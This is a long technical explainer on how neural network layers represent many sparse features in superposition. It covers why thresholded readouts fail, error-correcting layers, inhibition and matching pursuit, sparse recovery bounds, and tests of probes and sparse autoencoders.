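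Networks can also share dimensions without a cut at zero. Shi and colleagues discuss a model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) with quadratic activations, in which sharing can be beneficial if the features have a *kurtosis* above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, and it is high for features that are rarely active. An on/off feature has a kurtosis above 3 when it is on less than about 21% of the time. Feature directions in this model tend to form one large overlapping group, whereas those in the ReLU model form small separate shapes.

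### Why exact zeros help later layers

Small errors on absent features matter most when a later unit adds up many readouts. Suppose a unit sums 1,000 readouts to detect whether a text mentions any of 1,000 cities. In the layer with 512 dimensions, random directions and 20 active features, the interference on each absent feature has a standard deviation of 0.198. If the text mentions none of the cities, positive and negative interference partly cancel, but the sum is still typically off by about 6, while a mention of one city would add only 1.

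Cutting at zero without a threshold makes this worse, because it removes the negative interference that would have cancelled positive interference elsewhere. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) calls this effect a ratchet. In the city example, the average output for an absent feature rises from 0 to 0.079, so a thousand absent features add up to 79. The later unit could subtract 79, but this would only be right for inputs with 20 active features, since the total is 56 when ten are active.

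A threshold of 0.5 leaves about six of the thousand absent features above zero, most of them barely, and their outputs add up to 0.36 on average. Rescaling by 2 raises this total to 0.7, which is still close to the 1 that an active feature contributes. With a threshold of 0.7, the rescaled total is 0.03, but the readout misses about 6% of active features, and the interference on those it detects more than triples.

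### Removing noise between layers

A thresholded ReLU doesn't remove interference on active features, and in a deep network each layer adds errors of its own. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* warns that these errors may grow exponentially with depth, and it designs a correction layer to prevent this. The basic component subtracts one thresholded ReLU from another:

3 · max(0, r − 1/3) − 3 · max(0, r − 2/3)

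The output is 0 for any readout r up to 1/3 and 1 for any readout from 2/3 upwards, and it rises steeply in between. For on/off features, this removes all interference smaller than 1/3, whether the feature is present or absent. In the pentagon, it turns the readouts of 1.309 for two active neighbours into exactly 1. Errors between 1/3 and 1/2 shrink, but errors between 1/2 and 1 grow. For example, when features 2 and 5 are on, their readouts become 0, while the readout of the absent feature 1 rises from 0.618 to 0.854.

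Rounding every feature separately would take more units than the layer has dimensions. The design therefore assigns each feature a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign for each. A neuron adds the signed readouts of all its features and rounds the sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, which takes eight thresholded ReLUs. Few features are active, so the correct sum is nearly always a small whole number, and rounding recovers it if the accumulated noise is below 1/3. The rounded sums represent the same features in superposition, with less interference.

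A network that alternates these layers with layers that compute can follow a sparse circuit of n on/off values through many steps without the error building up. It needs a width of about n^(2/3)·k², up to logarithmic factors, and twice the circuit's depth. It may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the published argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

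The logarithmic factors are also large. With a million features, 10,000 dimensions and four active features, each neuron sums the readouts of about 5,000 features. Random directions give each readout an error of about 0.02, and with random signs the errors add up to about 1.4, four times the margin. Even with only 10,000 features, which could each have their own dimension, the error would exceed the margin in about 2% of the neurons. The construction shows that correction is possible in very wide layers, but it is little evidence that it is possible in layers of ordinary size.

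There is some evidence that language models correct errors too. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* cites experiments on GPT-2 small in which small changes to an activation vector hardly affected the output, and calls this weak evidence. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests more specifically whether a network responds differently along feature directions than along others. It fits an exponent that measures how selective the response is. An exponent of 2 would make the response a quadratic function with only d degrees of freedom, too few to favour more than d directions. Higher exponents let the strongest feature dominate and suppress interference from the rest. In several variations of the set-up, the fitted exponents were above 2 for one class of directions, which the study calls contrastive. It remains open whether trained networks correct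 errors with anything like the designed correction layers. The network in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* resembles other parts of the 2024 design, but it has only one layer, so there is nothing to correct between layers.

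## What a single thresholded unit still cannot tell apart

Rounding away errors takes several thresholded ReLUs for each sum. A single thresholded ReLU computes g · max(0, b·x − t), which depends on the activation vector x only through the readout b·x. Two activation vectors with the same readout therefore produce the same output, whatever the threshold t and scaling factor g. In the pentagon, a1 and 3.236a2 both have a readout of 1 along a1, so the decoder's unit for feature 1 outputs 1 for both. No other function of the readout would separate them either.

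### Flat response surfaces

The activation vectors with the same readout value form a flat surface perpendicular to the readout vector. In the pentagon this surface is a line, and in a layer with 4,096 dimensions it has 4,095 dimensions. From a unit's preferred input, one can move any distance at right angles to the readout vector without changing the response. A nonlinearity that acts on each readout separately can't prevent this, because its input stays the same. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) compared such surfaces in models of the visual cortex and found that they curved only when the units in a layer also influenced one another.

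A ReLU can't reverse the order of two readouts either, so a strong mixture with a higher readout than a weak target gets at least as high an output. For example, feature 1 at value 0.5 has a readout of 0.5 along a1, while features 2 and 5, both at value 1, together have a readout of 0.618. The pentagon decoder turns these readouts into outputs of 0.276 and 0.447. Raising the threshold to 0.55 would remove the target and keep the mixture.

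Rescaling the activation vector to a fixed length before reading it is a different kind of nonlinearity, because the length depends on every coordinate. Rescaling to length 1 separates a1 from 3.236a2, since their readouts become 1 and 0.309. But it also turns a2 + a5, which equals 0.618a1, into a1, so features 2 and 5 together can't be distinguished from feature 1 alone.

### Two active features in the pentagon

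Once two features can be on together, no threshold on the readout along a1 detects feature 1, because features 1 and 3 together give 0.191, which is less than the 0.618 from features 2 and 5. Other readout vectors fail too, as shown earlier with convex hulls, and the symmetry of the pentagon explains why tilting the vector away from a1 doesn't help. Reflecting the plane in the horizontal axis leaves a1 in place, swaps a2 with a5, and swaps a3 with a4. Suppose some readout vector (p, q) and threshold t detected feature 1 on all 16 on/off patterns with at most two active features. The mirror image (p, −q) would then work with the same threshold, because the reflection doesn't change whether a pattern contains feature 1.

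The readout along (p, 0) is the average of these two readouts, so it would also work, because two numbers above t average above t and two numbers at or below t average at or below t. But (p, 0) is a multiple of a1. If p is positive, features 1 and 3 together give a lower value than features 2 and 5 together. If p is zero or negative, feature 1 alone gives a value no higher than the empty input does. So no readout vector works for feature 1, and by rotation none works for the other four features.

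A single cut-off makes at least two errors across the 16 patterns. A cut-off of 0.8 on the readout along a1 reaches this minimum, with no false alarms and two misses, when feature 3 or feature 4 is on as well as feature 1. If each feature is independently on 5% of the time, this cut-off misses feature 1 in about one in ten of the inputs that contain it.

### The width that detection requires

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this failure for features that are either off (0) or on (1). Each feature has its own readout vector and threshold, and on every k-sparse input its readout must exceed the threshold exactly when the feature is on. For k below √n, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). This is the same lower bound as for linear accessibility, even though detection is the easier task. A width of order k² log n is again enough, because a readout with error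 below 1/2 exceeds 1/2 exactly when the feature is on.

The proof starts with the empty input, where every readout is 0 and every feature is off, so no threshold can be negative. When feature i alone is on, its readout bi·ai must exceed its threshold and is therefore positive. Dividing the readout vector and the threshold by bi·ai makes this readout equal to 1 and puts the threshold between 0 and 1. By the earlier argument from Alon's rank bound and Turán's theorem, some readout in a layer that is too narrow then has 2k overlaps larger than 1/k in absolute value, and at least k of them have the same sign.

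If those k overlaps are positive, turning on the k features while the target is off raises the readout above 1, causing a false alarm. The printed proof covers only this case. If the overlaps are negative, the same input lowers the readout, which is correct when the target is off. An error can then occur only when the target is on, when at most k − 1 other features can also be on. Their overlaps might lower the readout from 1 to just under 1/k, but a threshold close to 0 would still detect the target.

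The argument holds if "large" means above 1/(k − 1) in magnitude instead of 1/k. Any k − 1 large negative overlaps then add up to less than −1, so the readout falls below 0 even when the target is on. Since the threshold can't be negative, the unit fails to detect the target. With 20 active features, this change raises the cut-off for a large overlap from 0.05 to 0.053, and it affects only the constant in the width bound.

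The range of k needs some care as well. Alon's bound applies to the smaller tables only if n is above about 4k³, which for a million features means k up to about 60, whereas the theorem allows k up to 999. A direct count covers the rest. Any k other features must together leave an absent target's readout below 1, so fewer than k positive overlaps can reach 1/k, and the squares of the k largest add up to less than 1. The same reasoning with k − 1 features limits the negative overlaps. Including the target's own entry of 1, the squares in each row add up to less than 3 + n/(k − 1)², and the inequality behind the Welch bound gives

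d > n / (3 + n/(k − 1)²)

For k below √n, the right-hand side is more than (k − 1)²/4. Once k exceeds the cube root of n, log(n/k) is at most twice log k, so this matches the order in the theorem.

By the same count, detection with a million features requires at least 361 dimensions if 20 can be active, and the polynomial group-testing design achieves it with 4,141. If 100 can be active, detection requires at least 9,522. For linear recovery in this last case, Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an illustrative figure of about 20,000 dimensions, which assumes that the unknown constant in the lower bound is 1.

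Garg and colleagues show in a corollary that adding a bias and an activation function does not reduce the required width. Suppose each unit applies a non-decreasing function to its readout plus a bias, and that its output is positive exactly when its feature is on. Every input with the feature then has a higher output than every input without it. Because the function is non-decreasing, the inputs with the feature must also have higher readouts. Some threshold on the readout alone therefore separates the two groups, so the theorem applies. Garg and colleagues state the corollary for increasing functions, but the argument also covers functions with flat stretches, such as the ReLU.

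### Better estimates, same ranking

A ReLU can explain far more of a feature's variance than any linear readout, which seems hard to square with the corollary. Two features in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, show how both can be true. If each is on 5% of the time, the two decoders estimate feature 1 as follows:

| Active features | Activation | Best linear estimate | ReLU estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
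| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.45 | 0 |

The ReLU estimates are exact whenever at most one feature is on, while the linear estimates are off by 0.45 whenever exactly one is on. This accounts for the difference in explained variance. But with a cut-off of 0.3, both decoders give the same decisions, and both miss feature 1 when the two features are on together.

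A ReLU can make the ranking worse because it gives every readout below the threshold the same output. One common measure of ranking is the chance that a random input with the feature scores higher than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. For the pentagon, with each feature on 5% of the time, this chance is 99.0% for the readout along a1 and 95.6% for the decoder with a threshold of 0.309. Nearly all of the loss comes from inputs where feature 1 is on with feature 3 or feature 4. These inputs have a readout of 0.191 and the empty input has a readout of 0, but the decoder outputs 0 for both. The decoder still explains 87% of the variance, compared with 40% for the best linear readouts.

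One thresholded unit per feature still needs nearly k² dimensions to estimate every feature to within less than 1/2 on every k-sparse input. With estimates that accurate, a cut-off at 1/2 on the units' outputs would detect every on/off feature, so the corollary applies. Shi and colleagues caution that the lower bound for linear access does not apply to a decoder with additional nonlinear computation. This is right for average error and for decoders that combine several readouts, but too broad for one thresholded unit per feature.

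So a decoder can be nonlinear and still be subject to this bound. The corollary covers logistic probes, which pass one readout through a rising S-shaped curve, and sparse autoencoders whose encoder applies a ReLU to each readout. It does not cover encoders that keep only the k largest responses, because whether one unit stays on then depends on the others. Training with a ReLU may produce a different readout vector that ranks inputs better, but the bound holds for every choice of readout vectors. Like the other worst-case bounds, it does not rule out thresholds that nearly always work in much narrower layers, such as those in Vompa's analysis.

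### Activations that rise and fall

The corollary requires a function that never decreases. This excludes XOR, the standard example, which is 1 when exactly one of two on/off inputs is on. To compute XOR, a unit that receives the sum of the inputs (0, 1 or 2) has to respond only to 1. *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations*, a review of how biological neurons combine their inputs, points out that a threshold on a sum of excitatory inputs can compute AND or OR but not XOR. XOR requires either inhibition or a non-monotone function.

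*Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (2026) notes that the function sin(πr/2) turns sums of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 0. A unit with tanh, which only increases, gets at most three of the four XOR input patterns right. In experiments for *Growing Cosine Unit* (2021), a single neuron with an oscillating activation learned XOR exactly by ordinary gradient descent. Its decision boundary consisted of several parallel flat surfaces instead of one.

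The same trick works in the pentagon. On patterns with at most two active features, the readout along a1 is 0.191, 1 or 1.309 when feature 1 is on, and 0.309, 0.618 or at most 0 when it is off. A function that is positive between 0.1 and 0.25 and above 0.8, and zero elsewhere, correctly identifies whether feature 1 is on in all 16 patterns, which no thresholded ReLU can do.

With such functions, a single dimension can hold any number of on/off features. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) uses an encoding in which feature i adds 1/4^i to the activation. To read feature j, a unit multiplies the activation by 4^j to get r, then outputs sin(πr/2). Features before j contribute multiples of 4 to r, which don't affect the sine because it repeats every 4 units. Features after j contribute less than 1/3 in total. The output is above 0.866 if feature j is on and below 0.5 if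 it is off, even if all the other features are on.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes the same contrast using the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is d + 1 for readouts with a cut-off in d dimensions, but infinite for classifiers that test whether sin(wx) is at least 0, which have a single adjustable number, w.

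The one-dimensional encoding depends on unrealistic precision. Each feature uses two bits, so a 16-bit number can hold eight features, and an error in the last bits corrupts some of them. Shi and colleagues note more generally that only when precision is fixed does the number of dimensions limit how many messages a layer can distinguish.

Some widely used activation functions are slightly non-monotone. Swish, for example, dips to about −0.28 before it rises. The survey *How important are activation functions in regression and classification?* (2022) still groups Swish and the similar function Mish with the ReLU as functions that make XOR difficult for one neuron. Swish and Mish cross zero only once, so a cut-off at zero gives a single flat boundary. A cut-off below zero could use the dip to pick out a band of readouts, but a later layer would then have to respond to small negative outputs.

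If two inputs give the same readout, no function of that readout can separate them. In the pentagon, this problem arises even with only one active feature if feature values can be arbitrarily small. For any readout vector, if feature 1 changes the readout, at least one other feature changes it in the same direction, so a weak enough value of one matches some value of the other. For example, feature 1 at 0.309 and feature 2 at 1 both give 0.309 along a1. A second readout along a2 separates them, giving 0.095 for the first and 1 for the second.

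## What several units acting together can separate

A readout along a2 distinguishes a1 from 3.236a2, giving 0.309 for the first and 3.236 for the second. The unit for feature 1 responds equally to both because its output does not depend on that readout. When feature 2 has a value of 3.236, its interference accounts for the whole response along a1, leaving none to attribute to feature 1. Statisticians call this inference *explaining away*. The lower bounds for one thresholded readout per feature do not cover units that do this, because each unit's output depends on several readouts.

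### Inhibition

Units can *inhibit* each other, meaning that activity in one unit lowers the output of another. Suppose the unit for feature 1 subtracts from its readout any amount by which the readout along a2 exceeds 0.309. It does the same for a5, the other neighbour, and then replaces a negative result with zero. Feature 1 alone at value 1 causes no subtraction, because it produces exactly 0.309 along both neighbours. When the input is 3.236a2, the readout along a2 exceeds 0.309 by 2.927, so the output for feature 1 falls from 1 to 0.

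This rule subtracts too much when neighbours are active together. If features 1 and 2 both have value 1, both readouts are 1.309. The excess is 1, so the rule lowers the output for feature 1 from 1.309 to 0.309, although feature 2 contributed only 0.309 to that readout.

A better rule multiplies each neighbour's readout by its overlap with a1 before subtracting it. Writing r1, r2 and r5 for the readouts along a1, a2 and a5, the output for feature 1 is

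max(0, r1 − 0.309 · max(0, r2) − 0.309 · max(0, r5))

The inner cuts at zero are essential because inhibition between purely linear units only produces another linear readout. Without the cuts, the two subtractions would turn r1 into 0.809r1, since a2 + a5 is a multiple of a1.

The second rule still reduces feature 1 alone from 1 to 0.809, since the neighbours' readouts contain interference from feature 1. Subtracting the neighbours' corrected outputs would be more accurate, but those depend on the output for feature 1. A network can resolve this circularity by updating all its units repeatedly until their outputs settle.

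Rozell and three colleagues proposed such a network in 2008 and called it the *locally competitive algorithm*. One of them, Olshausen, in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits*, presents it as a possible mechanism for the sparse codes that brains seem to use. Each unit k has an internal state uk and an output yk = max(0, uk − t), where t is the threshold. The state moves steadily towards

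rk − (sum over the other units j of (ak·aj) · yj)

Each unit therefore inhibits another in proportion to its output and to the overlap between their directions. A unit below threshold outputs zero and inhibits nothing, so inhibition usually runs one way, from active units to inactive ones. If two directions have a negative overlap, the same formula makes one unit excite the other.

With a threshold of 0.1 and 3.236a2 as the input, unit 2 rises fastest. Unit 1 briefly switches on too, but the growing output of unit 2 pushes it back below threshold. Unit 2 settles at 3.136, which leaves unit 1 with a state of 1 − 0.309 × 3.136 = 0.031. The table compares the three versions of inhibition:

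| Input | Readout along a1 | Subtract neighbours' excess | Subtract overlap × readout | Settled network, threshold 0.1 | True value of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3.236a2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 + a2 | 1.309 | 0.309 | 0.905 | 0.924 | 1 |
| a2 + a5 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.5 | 0.518 | 0 |

The settled outputs minimize half the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction, plus the threshold t times the sum of the outputs. The second term penalizes larger outputs, so the active outputs are slightly too low. All three versions respond to a2 + a5, because that vector equals 0.618a1.

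### Curved response surfaces

The settled network does not respond equally to all the points on the vertical line through a1. As the threshold approaches zero, its output for feature 1 at the point (p, q) approaches

max(0, p − 0.325|q|)

This output falls from 1 at a1 = (1, 0) to 0 at 3.236a2 = (1, 3.078). Above the horizontal axis it equals the readout with vector (1, −0.325), which ignores feature 2, and below the axis it equals the readout with vector (1, 0.325), which ignores feature 5. Either vector alone would double the interference from the neighbour it doesn't ignore, but the network switches between them. As long as feature values are not negative, the result is exact whenever one feature or two neighbouring features are active. Points with equal output now form a V, rather than a straight line, with arms that bend away from the origin.

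Paiton and colleagues give a general reason to expect such bending. Moving the input at right angles to one unit's direction leaves that unit's readout unchanged. If the layer has more units than input dimensions, and their directions span the input space, the same movement must change some other unit's readout. If the units inhibit one another, that change usually affects the first unit's output too.

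To measure the bending, they trained locally competitive networks on image patches of 256 pixels, using 512, 1,024 or 2,560 units (2, 4 or 10 times the number of pixels). In each network, they picked 100 units at random and examined 600 planes through each unit's direction. For half of these planes, the second axis came from another unit's direction, which makes competition likely. For the rest, it was random. They recorded the unit's response at 900 points in each plane, or 54 million inputs per network, and fitted a quadratic curve to the points where the response was half its maximum. The curve's squared term is zero for units that do not interact, because their response surfaces are flat.

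The curves bent away from the origin in nearly all the planes relevant to the data. They bent more in networks with more units, although the networks with 2 and 4 times as many units as pixels differed little compared with the largest one.

Paiton and colleagues also tested whether curved surfaces make units more selective. They trained three networks of 768 units each on a million natural image patches: a linear network, one that applied an S-shaped function to each readout, and a locally competitive one. They then showed each unit striped patterns at 16 orientations and eight positions, using that unit's preferred stripe width. The competitive units were the most selective for orientation, and the researchers checked that differences in preferred stripe width did not explain this.

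A second test compared the competitive network with a linear network that had identical directions. In the competitive network, fewer natural patches produced at least half of a unit's maximum response, and those patches lay at smaller angles to the unit's direction. The patches came from a set of 100,000 according to the main text, but 10,000 according to the appendix.

The second test does not isolate the effect of inhibition, because the competitive units also have a threshold. A unit that outputs its readout minus t reaches half its maximum output when the readout is halfway between t and its maximum, whereas a linear unit does so at half the maximum readout. A threshold alone would therefore reduce the count, even with flat surfaces. The striped patterns provide a comparison with another nonlinearity, but that network had learned different directions. The curvature measurements are better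 evidence that inhibition itself changes which inputs a unit confuses.

Paiton and colleagues also tested whether inhibition makes a network harder to fool. They used classifiers for handwritten digits and for small grey photographs, with or without a competitive first layer. An algorithm altered each image until the classifier assigned a wrong label with 90% confidence. The networks with a competitive layer required larger alterations in all but one comparison. Both designs classified about 98% of unaltered digits correctly, but the competitive versions were one to five percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs.

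Curved surfaces can arise without inhibition between units in the same layer. Two layers of ordinary units can produce the pentagon's V, since |q| equals max(0, q) + max(0, −q) and a second layer can subtract 0.325 times that sum from p. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that deeper networks could imitate the competitive network but point out that ordinary training does not guarantee this.

### Subtracting one feature at a time

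*Matching pursuit* selects features one at a time instead of having them all compete at once. It finds the feature with the strongest readout, assigns the readout's value to that feature, subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation vector, and then reads what is left. If the input is 3.236a2, the strongest readout is 3.236, along a2. Subtracting 3.236a2 leaves nothing, so feature 1 correctly gets the value 0. If the input is a1, matching pursuit selects feature 1 and stops.

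The value estimated in the first selection includes some of the signal from other active features. If feature 1 has value 1 and feature 2 has value 0.5, the strongest readout is 1.155, along a1. Subtracting 1.155a1 leaves a readout of 0.452 along a2. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* corrects this by re-estimating the values of all the selected features together after each selection. Once it has selected features 1 and 2, the only values that reproduce the activation vector are 1 and 0.5.

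Removing strong features makes weak ones much easier to detect. Suppose a layer with 512 dimensions and random directions contains ten features at value 1 and ten at value 0.2. Interference on an absent feature initially has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a weak feature's value is 1.4 standard deviations. After the procedure removes the ten strong features, the standard deviation falls to about 0.028, and a weak feature's value is about seven standard deviations.

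A threshold on the original readouts has to detect even the weakest active feature, but a matching pursuit step works if the strongest readout belongs to any active feature. Suppose all directions have length 1, the overlap between any two is at most μ in size, and the largest of the k active values is v. The readout for the feature with value v is at least v − (k − 1)μv, while the readout for any absent feature is at most kμv. The first selection is therefore correct if (2k − 1)μ is less than 1.

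Orthogonal matching pursuit then leaves a remainder that is a weighted sum of the active features' directions and is perpendicular to the directions already selected. The same argument applies to this remainder, so the procedure recovers every value exactly after at most k selections. In the 10,201-dimensional layer based on group-testing pools, overlaps are at most 2/101, so the procedure works for up to 25 active features of any strength. With 20 active features, linear readouts in that layer could be off by as much as 0.396.

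This guarantee still requires a width of order k², since no large set of directions can have overlaps much smaller than 1/√d. When overlaps are larger, a mixture can make the first selection wrong. Take three feature directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.529), and suppose the first two features are on. Their readouts are both 1, but the third feature's is 1.2, so matching pursuit selects it first. If it stops after two selections, it returns a wrong answer, even though the three directions are linearly independent and each feature has an exact linear readout. A third selection would let orthogonal matching pursuit set the wrongly selected feature's coefficient back to zero.

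### Normalization

Dividing the activation vector by its length separates a1 from 3.236a2. The response to feature 2 alone then stays at 0.309 however strong the feature is, so no other single feature can match feature 1. But the division also makes a2 + a5 identical to a1, although a plain threshold could separate those two without the division.

Normalization also discards the vector's length, which is evidence of how strong the features are. If feature 1 is the only active feature, its response is 1 however weak it is, and normalization enlarges even a very short vector of noise to full length.

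Adding a constant to the length before dividing preserves some information about strength. Models of the visual system include a related operation called *divisive normalization*, which Paiton and colleagues list as another way for units to influence each other. For the pentagon, r1/(1 + length of x) is 0.5 for a1, 0.382 for a2 + a5, and 0.236 for 3.236a2. A cut-off of 0.45 therefore separates feature 1 at full strength from the other two inputs. Feature 2 alone stays below 0.309 on this measure, however strong it is. But feature 1 at value 0.5 gives only 0.333, which is less than the value for a2 + a5.

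Neither form of division changes the order of the readouts on a single input. Inhibition and matching pursuit can change it because they use information about which other features are active, whereas the length combines all the features into one number.

### Sparse recovery

All the features can be estimated together by searching for the sparsest set of values that explains the activation vector. This *sparse recovery* problem is to find values z1 to zn, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

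z1·a1 + z2·a2 + … + zn·an = x

When the true input has at most k active features, the search has a unique correct answer if every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent. This independence condition is equivalent to Donoho and Elad's requirement that k be less than half the spark.

In principle, 2k dimensions are enough to identify k active features. If the feature directions are in general position, an activation vector in 40 dimensions uniquely determines which 20 features out of a million are active. But there are about 4 × 10^101 ways to choose 20 features from a million, so trying them all is impossible. Many of these combinations would also produce nearly the same activation vector, so even slight noise could change which combination fits best.

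A practical method, called *basis pursuit* or *ℓ1 minimization*, replaces the count of active features with the sum of their absolute values:

minimize |z1| + |z2| + … + |zn|, subject to z1·a1 + … + zn·an = x

The vector x = 3.236a2 can be explained by feature 2 alone, with a total of 3.236, or as a1 + 2.618a2 + a3, with a total of 4.618. Because every direction has length 1, no explanation can have a total smaller than the length of x. A single active feature reaches this minimum, and a mixture could match it only if all its contributions pointed the same way. So basis pursuit could recover the values of a million features from two dimensions if only one feature is ever active, there is no noise, and no two directions lie on the same line.

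When more features are active, the smallest total may not identify the right ones. Writing a1 + a2 in terms of features 1 and 2 gives a total of 2, but the same vector equals −1.618a4, which has a total of only 1.618. If feature values cannot be negative, this second solution is ruled out and the search returns the correct values. With that restriction, basis pursuit in the pentagon gives the same V-shaped response as the competitive network does when its threshold approaches zero.

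For larger k, Garg and colleagues cite the classical result of compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. There are sets of directions in a width of order

k log(n/k)

from which ℓ1 minimization recovers every k-sparse set of feature values exactly. For a million features with 20 active, k ln(n/k) is about 216. Doubling the number of active features raises it to 405, slightly less than double. The result leaves a constant factor unspecified, so these figures show how the width grows, not how many dimensions are enough.

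Vompa's width for linear readouts also grows roughly in proportion to k, but it is sufficient only for typical inputs. At such a width, sparse recovery works for all k-sparse inputs in the same layer, including those a linear readout would get wrong.

Vompa gives three conditions for recovery under noise. The decoder must have the correct feature directions, the noise must have a known limit, and the directions must satisfy the restricted isometry property for 2k active features, with a deviation of at most about 41%. The errors in the recovered values are then at most proportional to the noise. Vompa also notes that stable recovery of this kind requires a width of at least order k log(n/k).

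The 41% condition is stricter than independence. With directions of length 1, it rules out any overlap larger than about 0.41 in size, because the difference between two strongly overlapping directions is too short. The pentagon fails it, but basis pursuit with non-negative values still works on all its single features and neighbouring pairs, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Features that a network has learned to place close together, such as those that often occur in the same texts, would also violate it.

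When feature directions are close together, small errors can cause large changes in the recovered values. Suppose the directions of two active features are only 10 degrees apart and both values are 1. An error of length 0.1, at right angles to the first direction, changes the recovered values to about 0.43 and 1.58. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) finds a similar weakness in practice and attributes it to combinations of active directions that nearly cancel. A nearest-neighbour classifier did worse on the sparse codes than on the original images. A competitive layer may therefore resist one kind of alteration while its code remains sensitive to others, which limits what one can infer from Paiton and colleagues' results.

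Sparse recovery also needs more computation than a single readout per feature. One method that Vompa describes, *iterative hard thresholding*, starts with linear readouts and keeps the k largest as estimates. It then applies the readouts to the part of the input that these estimates don't explain, adds the results to the estimates, and again keeps the k largest. With k = 2, an input of a1 + a2, and negative estimates discarded, the estimates for both features are 1.309, then 0.905, then 1.03, and they continue to approach 1. The interference is the same as in a linear readout, but each round estimates how much of it the active features have caused.

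Each round of such a method uses weighted sums and a nonlinearity, so a deep network can perform several rounds in successive layers. Vompa cites LISTA, a network that Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010. LISTA runs a fixed number of rounds of a related method, with learned weights. The related method applies a threshold to the estimates instead of keeping a fixed number of them. The compressed sensing guarantee may not hold for a network that runs only a few rounds or has learned the wrong directions.

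### Collisions and limits on feature values

No amount of interaction can separate a collision, because every unit receives the same activation vector in both cases. A decoder can give the correct answer only if some restriction on the feature values excludes all but one candidate. The pentagon has several examples:

| Two explanations of the same vector | Restriction | Remaining explanation |
|---|---|---|
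| a1, or 1.618(a2 + a5) | No value above 1 | a1 |
| 0.618a1, or a2 + a5 | At most one active feature | 0.618a1 |
| 0.618a1, or a2 + a5 | Every value is 0 or 1 | a2 + a5 |
| a1 + a2, or −1.618a4 | No negative values | a1 + a2 |
| No features, or all five at value 1 | At most four active features | No features |

For the vector (0.618, 0), two different restrictions lead to opposite conclusions about feature 1. Basis pursuit always returns feature 1 at 0.618. If features can only be off or on, that answer is wrong, and further units can use this restriction to correct it. An output of 0.618 then indicates that feature 1 is off and both its neighbours are on.

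With at most two features on, feature 1 is therefore on exactly when its own output is 1, the output for feature 2 is 0.618 (features 1 and 3 are on), or the output for feature 5 is 0.618 (features 1 and 4 are on). This rule correctly identifies whether feature 1 is on in all 16 patterns, which no single thresholded readout can do.

If all 32 on/off patterns can occur, only the empty pattern and the one with all five features on produce the same vector. Every other pair of patterns produces vectors at least 0.382 apart. A decoder that chooses the nearest possible vector therefore identifies every pattern with at most four active features, as long as any error in the activation vector is shorter than 0.191.

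When values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and two features can be active, both 0.618a1 and a2 + a5 remain possible. The best a decoder can do is choose the more common explanation, and it will be wrong whenever the other one occurs.

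## Tests on probes, sparse autoencoders and language models

The iterative decoders described so far all use the true feature directions. Someone studying a trained network has to learn the directions from its activation vectors and has no list of true features to check them against. Experimenters choose the features in synthetic data, so they can measure whether a method recovers them. For a trained network, they have only indirect measures, such as how well the learned features reconstruct the activation vectors or help to classify texts.

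### Withholding combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well decoders work on new combinations of features from their training data. Each synthetic input had k active features with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compressed the n feature values into d dimensions. The task was to decide whether feature 1 was above 0.5.

In the training data, features from the second half of the list were active only when feature 1 was inactive, while other features from the first half could be active with or without it. The test data combined feature 1 only with features from the second half. A probe could therefore gain accuracy in training by responding negatively to second-half features, but the same response would make it miss feature 1 in the test.

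The study compared four kinds of method:

- A linear probe, fitted with the true feature values and labels.
- Sparse autoencoders, most of which estimate all the feature values in one step. Their encoders applied a ReLU, a JumpReLU (which passes a readout on unchanged once it exceeds a threshold) or a TopK rule (which keeps only the k largest readouts). A further version used matching pursuit.
- FISTA with the true directions. FISTA is a fast iterative method that minimizes the same quantity as the settled competitive network, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on large feature values.
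- DL-FISTA, which has to learn the directions too. It alternates between estimating feature values and improving the directions.

One score was the average correlation between each true feature and the output that matched it best, with each output used only once. The other was the accuracy of a simple classifier that used each method's outputs to do the task. With 100 features, ten of them active, 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training inputs, the results were roughly as follows:

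| Method | Correlation with true features, familiar combinations | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA, true directions | Near 1 | 88% |
| DL-FISTA | 0.98 | 88% |
| Linear probe | Not stated | 68% |
| ReLU and TopK autoencoders | 0.35–0.45 | Below the linear probe |

Guessing would score 50%, because feature 1 is always active in the test and its value exceeds 0.5 half the time. A readout along feature 1's own direction should score about 80%, since interference from nine other features has a standard deviation of about 0.25 in this layer. The fitted probe did worse than that, as expected if it had learned the shortcut. The linear probe's shortfall was smaller in another experiment with up to 500 features, where it reached 83% and DL-FISTA reached 92%.

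As the training data grew from 100 to 100,000 inputs, the ReLU and TopK autoencoders improved only slightly, and the JumpReLU autoencoder's correlation fell from 0.45 to below 0.1. DL-FISTA's correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.98 with the first 1,000 inputs.

Another experiment increased the number of features n from 50 to 10,000, with k = 10 active, 5,000 training inputs and a width of roughly 2k ln(n/k). Given the true directions, FISTA stayed close to perfect and classified about 97% of the withheld combinations correctly. DL-FISTA's correlation dropped to about 0.3 at 10,000 features, and it no longer outperformed the linear probe. So the activation vectors still contained the information, but none of the methods that had to learn the directions could extract it at that scale.

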